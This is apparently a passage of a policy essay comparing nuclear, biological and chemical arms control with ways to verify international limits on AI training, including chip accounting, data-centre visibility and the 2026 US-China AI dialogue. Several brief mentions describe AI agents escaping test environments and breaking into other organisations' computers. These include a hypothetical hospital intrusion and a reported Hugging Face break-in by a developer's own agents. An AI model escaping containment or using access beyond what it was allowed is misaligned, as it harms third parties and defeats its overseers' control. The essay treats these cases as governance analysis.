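material unaccounted for = opening stock + material received − material shipped − closing stock

A plant that starts with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 100 and ships 80 should have 520 kilograms left. If inspectors measure 512, then 8 kilograms are missing, which is the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a first bomb. Inspectors also use cameras and seals, and they aim to detect within about a month the loss of plutonium that is ready for weapons use.

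Measurement errors mean that inspectors can't rely on bookkeeping alone at large plutonium plants. Such a plant might handle 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. If its measurements are off by 1 per cent, the error is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs.

Bookkeeping also misses plants that a government never declares. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme, partly at a site they regularly visited. The IAEA then drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access and lets them look for traces of undeclared work. A government can also avoid inspections by withdrawing from the treaty, as North Korea did in 2003.

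In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them now. Alliances and cost account for some of the difference, since a country under American protection has less need of its own bomb. Even so, nuclear nonproliferation is the strongest example of a lasting limit on weapons development. It did not at first require the leading powers to give up anything, so it is a better model for stopping AI from spreading to new countries than for slowing the United States and China.

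### One-point safety

Weapons designers also accepted limits that needed no treaty. Most nuclear warheads contain plutonium surrounded by ordinary explosive. To cause a nuclear blast, the explosive has to squeeze the plutonium evenly, so it must detonate at several points at once. A fire or a plane crash would probably set it off at only one point.

The American standard, set in 1968, is that if a nuclear weapon's explosive detonates at any single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT must be no more than one in a million. Designers had been working towards this since the 1950s. They couldn't run a million trials, so they combined calculations with a few experiments at the most dangerous points. In some, they started with very little fissile material and added more in small steps until they could just measure a chain reaction.

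Accidents then tested the designs when American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968. The conventional explosive in several of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

This standard is a useful precedent for AI safety cases because it applied during design, addressed a specific failure and set a number that designers had to meet. A country could adopt it without trusting its rivals, since no country benefits from a bomb that explodes by accident on its own airfield. But safety measures sometimes made weapons less reliable. A safety device in one submarine missile warhead turned out to be prone to breaking, which would have left many of the warheads useless. Another weakness is that the government that built the bombs also decided whether they were safe.

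AI developers could set a similar limit on how often an agent escapes a test environment, but they would have more trouble proving they had met it because they lack a comparable theory of how models behave.

### Two treaties that ban development

The Biological Weapons Convention bans more than the nuclear treaties do. In its first article, which Wain-Hobson quotes in *Virus Research of Concern*, members promise never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire" microbes or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. A project's legality therefore depends on its purpose, so a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to make a weapon.

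The purpose of research is hard to inspect. Wain-Hobson compares a military project to enhance a virus with a civilian one and finds that they differ mainly in intent, since both could produce the same dangerous strain. Milton Leitenberg, a historian of biological weapons, tells him that all biological weapons research is also research of concern.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government signed in 1972 and then greatly expanded its weapons programme, much of it under the cover of a civilian drug organisation. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. Its scientists made anthrax bacteria resistant to eight antibiotics, according to a history that Wain-Hobson cites. Even the anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk in 1979 did not fully expose the programme.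 Western governments learned its scale from scientists who defected, starting in 1989, and Russia admitted to it in 1992.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. Talks on the international control of atomic energy faced much the same problem in 1946, but it is worse in biology because there is so little to count. A few cells can grow into a large culture within days, so an empty freezer is weak evidence that a state has no weapons programme.

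The Chemical Weapons Convention also bans development, but it has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Members declare their weapons, the plants that made them and the factories that use certain chemicals, and inspectors visit to check these declarations. A country may make up to a total of one tonne of the deadliest agents for research and protection. By July 2023 members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes of chemical agents.

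Some governments still cheated on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria joined in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a nerve agent from a family that Soviet chemists had developed in secret, and the British government blamed Russia. The convention's lists of controlled chemicals didn't include that family until 2020, although its general ban already covered any poison meant as a weapon. Inspectors are good at checking declared stocks and large factories but much less likely to find a small team working on something new.

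The Chemical Weapons Convention is probably the closest match for an AI agreement because private companies make chemicals, as they do AI models. Chemical companies worried about their trade secrets but helped design the inspections. The rules let a factory cover sensitive equipment or documents as long as it shows its compliance another way.

### What AI has in common with the successes

Controls worked best when there was something scarce to count, sites were hard to hide, few countries were involved, and leaders on both sides feared the same outcome. Governments also gave up weapons more easily when they thought the weapons would be of little use. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because his advisers thought nuclear weapons made it unnecessary.

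#### Scarce chips

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. In a 2024 RAND report on AI governance, Michael Vermeer compared nuclear technology with the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and distinguished governing physical things from governing things like software. Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to a physical bottleneck. Inspectors can count them, and one company in Taiwan makes most of them, using machines that only one Dutch company can build.

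Accounting errors matter for chips as they do for plutonium. Suppose a country has a million advanced chips and inspectors can't account for 2 per cent of them. If each of the 20,000 missing chips does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they do 8 × 10^18. They could complete a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in several American proposals, in about 145 days. People can also use a chip for dangerous work without moving it from where inspectors counted it, whereas a bomb-maker has to extract plutonium from a power station's fuel.

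The United States already restricts chip exports to China, but it does so to win the competition rather than as part of an agreement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, is the most advanced one China can buy, and only with a licence. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own supply, though he thought China was probably many years behind. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for Chinese companies that rent computing power in other countries. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, US officials are also investigating possible smuggling.

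Export controls may delay China, but they also give it a strong reason to make its own chips, which American officials couldn't count. In 1944 two of Roosevelt's science advisers warned that the United States couldn't monopolise the raw materials for the bomb and that others could catch up in about four years. If China built a complete chip industry of its own, any later agreement would have to cover Chinese chip factories from the start.

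#### Visible data centres

A training run on 25,000 chips, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each with cooling, draws about 35 megawatts, as much as some 30,000 American homes. Satellites can see buildings of that size, and electricity companies know who their large customers are. This makes big data centres easier to find than biological laboratories. But a legal data centre and an illegal one may look alike, because the difference is in the software. A developer might also spread a run over many small sites, and better training methods will reduce the number of chips needed.

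#### Copies of the weights

Inspectors can count finished missiles but not copies of a file, so an agreement that covered only finished models would be almost impossible to check. One side could keep a forbidden model on a few hard drives. Inspectors would have to concentrate on training, while the work still needs thousands of chips, and they would have to act quickly. The IAEA's one-month target would be adequate for a four-month training run, but an annual visit would not.

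#### Few developers, but great commercial value

A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, train the most capable models, so an agreement between the two governments could cover most of those companies. Each government would first need the legal power to inspect its own companies. Current American laws mostly require companies to publish and follow their own safety plans.

Zaidi and Dafoe point out that nuclear technology had little commercial value in the 1940s, whereas AI is already a major industry. They also note that a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can survive an attack and strike back, but there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful. Rival states would therefore give up more by limiting AI than by limiting nuclear weapons, and a state that cheated would gain more.

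#### Shared fear

World leaders had seen photographs of Hiroshima before they discussed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, but they still did not agree to it. The AI incidents of 2026 did far less damage than the bombing of Hiroshima. American and Soviet leaders agreed to a test ban only after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had brought them close to war.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that in November 2026 President Trump described AI as "almost completely good", with "some bad elements". Bessent wants American companies to keep their lead as a defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks. American officials thought about the bomb in much the same way in 1946, when some called it "the winning weapon".

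Zaidi and Dafoe saw some advantages over 1946, including that today's great powers know far more about each other, but they were writing in 2021, before the worst of the dispute over chips.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

Chinese and American officials held their first discussion of AI in September 2026, during trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to the nuclear hotline. It quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI.

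On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be the only part of the dialogue to deal with development. A week later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

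Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA reports that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Chinese state media quoted Xi as saying the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

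The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that Trump and Xi promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, and that China had threatened to retaliate against the new chip rules. Trump said at the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The leaders were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

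None of this limits what either country may build. The nuclear hotline didn't limit weapons either, but Washington and Moscow set it up in 1963, a few weeks before they signed the test ban. An incident channel might be similarly useful. If an American agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, a quick message could stop Beijing from treating it as an attack. But a government can't report an incident that its companies haven't noticed, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents were responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

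### How a limit on AI could be verified

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND study by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work. One relies on security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through programmes that protect whistleblowers. If one method failed, the others might still detect cheating. Some of the technology doesn't exist yet, and nobody has thoroughly tested the rest against a determined opponent.

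Several of these methods try to solve the problem that defeated the Baruch Plan, proving compliance without giving away secrets. For example, a monitoring device could record a short digital fingerprint of the data going in and out of a group of chips. Inspectors would later pick a few moments at random, and the developer would repeat the calculations from those moments on a sealed computer that both countries trusted. If the fingerprints matched, the inspectors would know what kind of work the chips had done without taking the model. Negotiators would still have to agree on who built the sealed computer.

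The best way to find out whether monitoring works is to test it. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists visited each other's nuclear test sites and measured an explosion at each, to compare ways of checking a limit on the size of tests. Both countries ratified the limit in 1990. The United States and China could run a similar experiment at one data centre in each country. The host would hide forbidden training runs among ordinary work, and the visitors would try to detect them. A separate team would try to steal the host's secrets through the monitoring equipment.

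The experiment would need many trials to be informative. Even if inspectors detected all of 30 hidden runs, the true rate of missed runs could be as high as 10 per cent, by the rule of thumb that Lipsitch and Inglesby applied to laboratory infections. The experiment would also have to include attempts to tamper with the devices, since a government would try much harder to cheat than a cooperative host would.

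Inspectors would also need a reliable count of chips. They could compare factories' production records with the chips in declared data centres. If the chips unaccounted for could complete a forbidden training run within a few months, the count wouldn't be accurate enough, even if both governments were honest.

If a developer trained a leading model on a few thousand ordinary chips, or across hundreds of small sites that no inspector noticed, counting chips and watching large buildings would no longer be enough to verify a limit. An agreement would then depend mostly on whistleblowers and spies, as the Biological Weapons Convention did when the Soviet Union broke it.
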